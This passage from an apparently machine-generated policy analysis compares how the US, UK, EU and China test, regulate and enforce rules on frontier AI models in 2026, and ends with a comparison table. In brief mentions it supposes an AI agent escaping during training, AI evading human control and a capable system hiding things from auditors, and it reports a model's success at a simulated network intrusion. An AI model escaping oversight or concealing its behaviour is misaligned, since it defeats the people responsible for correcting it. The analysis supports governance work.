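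In April 2026 the institute published its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed Washington and Beijing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The British result gave independent support to Anthropic's earlier claim that the model was too capable at hacking for a general release, which a sceptic could have dismissed as advertising. The simulated network had no human defenders, however, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

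Britain evaluates AI models well, but it cannot require companies to provide them. UK AISI works through agreements with developers and has no power to delay a release or order a fix. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but in 2026 the institute still depended on their consent.

This dependence has some advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer, and the institute can change its methods without going through Parliament. But companies have agreed to cooperate partly because the tests are useful to them and rarely delay anything. If the testers advised against releasing a model worth billions of pounds, the developer could ignore the advice, the next developer could refuse them access, and ministers would have no ready legal way to intervene.

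The most capable models come mostly from American companies. Britain could make access to its market conditional on testing, but a company might launch elsewhere first. UK AISI's influence comes from its knowledge, which other governments can use if they choose.

### The European Union's new powers

The European Union has extensive legal powers over AI developers but a short record of using them. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the largest models have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing serious risks, protecting the models against theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that these extra duties apply when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

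Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of up to 60 scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

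0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

These powers are much better suited to AI than American export controls. Officials can ask for evidence about how a model behaves and order a fix for the specific problem they find. Companies also know the rules in advance and can challenge a decision in court.

The European Commission's powers over AI models were only four months old in December 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission issued its first fine under its law on social media and other online services in December 2025, fining the network X €120 million two years after opening formal proceedings. A case about an AI model could take just as long. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so the Commission's power to demand immediate measures may matter more than its fines.

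The AI Office has some informal influence while it waits. In 2025, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that describes how they can meet their duties, but Meta refused. Officials can check a company's conduct against the code. However, the AI Office has only a little over 100 staff, whose work covers much more than the most capable models, and it has to compete with AI companies for people who can evaluate those models.

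The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to models that a company uses only in its own laboratory. An agent that escapes during training may therefore do damage before the Act clearly applies to it.

### China's rules for public services

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies must complete both before the public can use the service. Officials had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

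A 2024 technical standard requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When people check a sample of the answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, but the first risks it lists are political, such as content that threatens the government or national unity.

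This gives Chinese officials a much clearer view of public AI services than their American counterparts have, and they can stop a launch without first showing that the service has harmed anyone. They also enforce the rules after launch. The regulator said that it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign, including apps and agents that broke the rules.

The regulator has since turned to services that imitate people, such as chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Rules on these services took effect in July 2026. A draft published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human employee take over when a user talked about suicide. It would also have required a security assessment for services with more than a million registered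 users. Officials quickly produced detailed rules about a harm that most governments have barely addressed.

China's AI rules contain little about the dangers of a highly capable agent. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could have an accident like the one at OpenAI without having filed anything for the model involved. China published guidance in 2025 that discusses AI escaping human control, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. Outsiders do not know what the security services privately require of the laboratories, so they could be underestimating how much officials know.

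China is probably weakest at correcting faulty AI rules. Its regulator revises rules often and does not need to wait for a legislature. But journalists and academics have little freedom to report that a rule has failed, so officials may learn of its faults late.

### Proposals to build capacity

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that AI companies either evaluate their own models or choose the firm that does. To make private auditors more trustworthy, they propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would still pay, but they could not choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

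The idea resembles the American system for company audits, in which an independent board oversees the auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer it to a conventional regulator partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. In *Loper Bright* the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission.

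There is good evidence that neutral assignment of auditors works in at least one setting. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

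Pollution is easier to measure than the honesty of an AI model. The rechecks in Gujarat worked because a second person could repeat the reading at the same chimney. An AI clearinghouse would do well on questions with clear answers, such as whether an agent stayed within its permissions, and worse on whether a very capable system is hiding something. It would also need a government body able to recheck the audits, so it could not replace CAISSI altogether. Because the fees are optional in this proposal, the least careful developer could stay out.

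Other proposals concern what a government would do in an emergency. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies add AI to their existing plans for responding to cyber incidents. Officials would need to settle in advance who can order a data centre to shut down, how to reach its engineers at night, and how to communicate if an AI agent had broken into the usual networks. They would also need to preserve the computer logs, since engineers may want to delete the affected systems before anyone knows what happened.

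Governments can test their emergency plans for AI through regular exercises, as they do for nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required nuclear power stations and local authorities to prepare emergency plans and practise them in a full exercise every two years. Exercises can reveal problems before a real emergency, such as a wrong telephone number or two agencies each expecting the other to act. They could also test the planned incident channel between the United States and China. Companies would need to take part in AI exercises, because officials do not operate the data centres or know the models well enough to stop them safely.

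Governments can also usefully plan for AI emergencies before researchers agree about alignment, because planning requires staff and legal authority but no theory of how a superintelligence would behave. However, plans help only with emergencies that people notice in time.

### Five functions in four jurisdictions

The entries below are judgements about the position in early December 2026, and secrecy makes those for the United States and China less certain.

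| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Partial. Federal access is voluntary, but California requires reports of serious incidents | Good access to leading models, with the developers' consent | Developers must provide documents and report serious incidents | Good for public services, uncertain for models inside laboratories |
| Judging | Skilled in hacking, mostly in secret. CAISSI is small and has stopped publishing | The best public record, especially on hacking and safeguards | A small expert staff that can hire outsiders | Detailed tests of what services say, little public evidence on agents |
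| Deciding | Fast, but dependent on the president and his officials | No power over the release of a model | Clear legal rules, probably slow | Fast, often before a service reaches the public |
| Enforcing | Strong through export controls, absent from the accord | None over developers who refuse testing | Strong on paper, with fines and withdrawal, but new | Strong against services in China |
| Correcting | Weak while findings stay secret. The task force reports in February 2027 | Publishes findings and improves its tests, but cannot change the law | Can update guidance and thresholds, while changing the Act takes years | Revises rules quickly, with little outside criticism |
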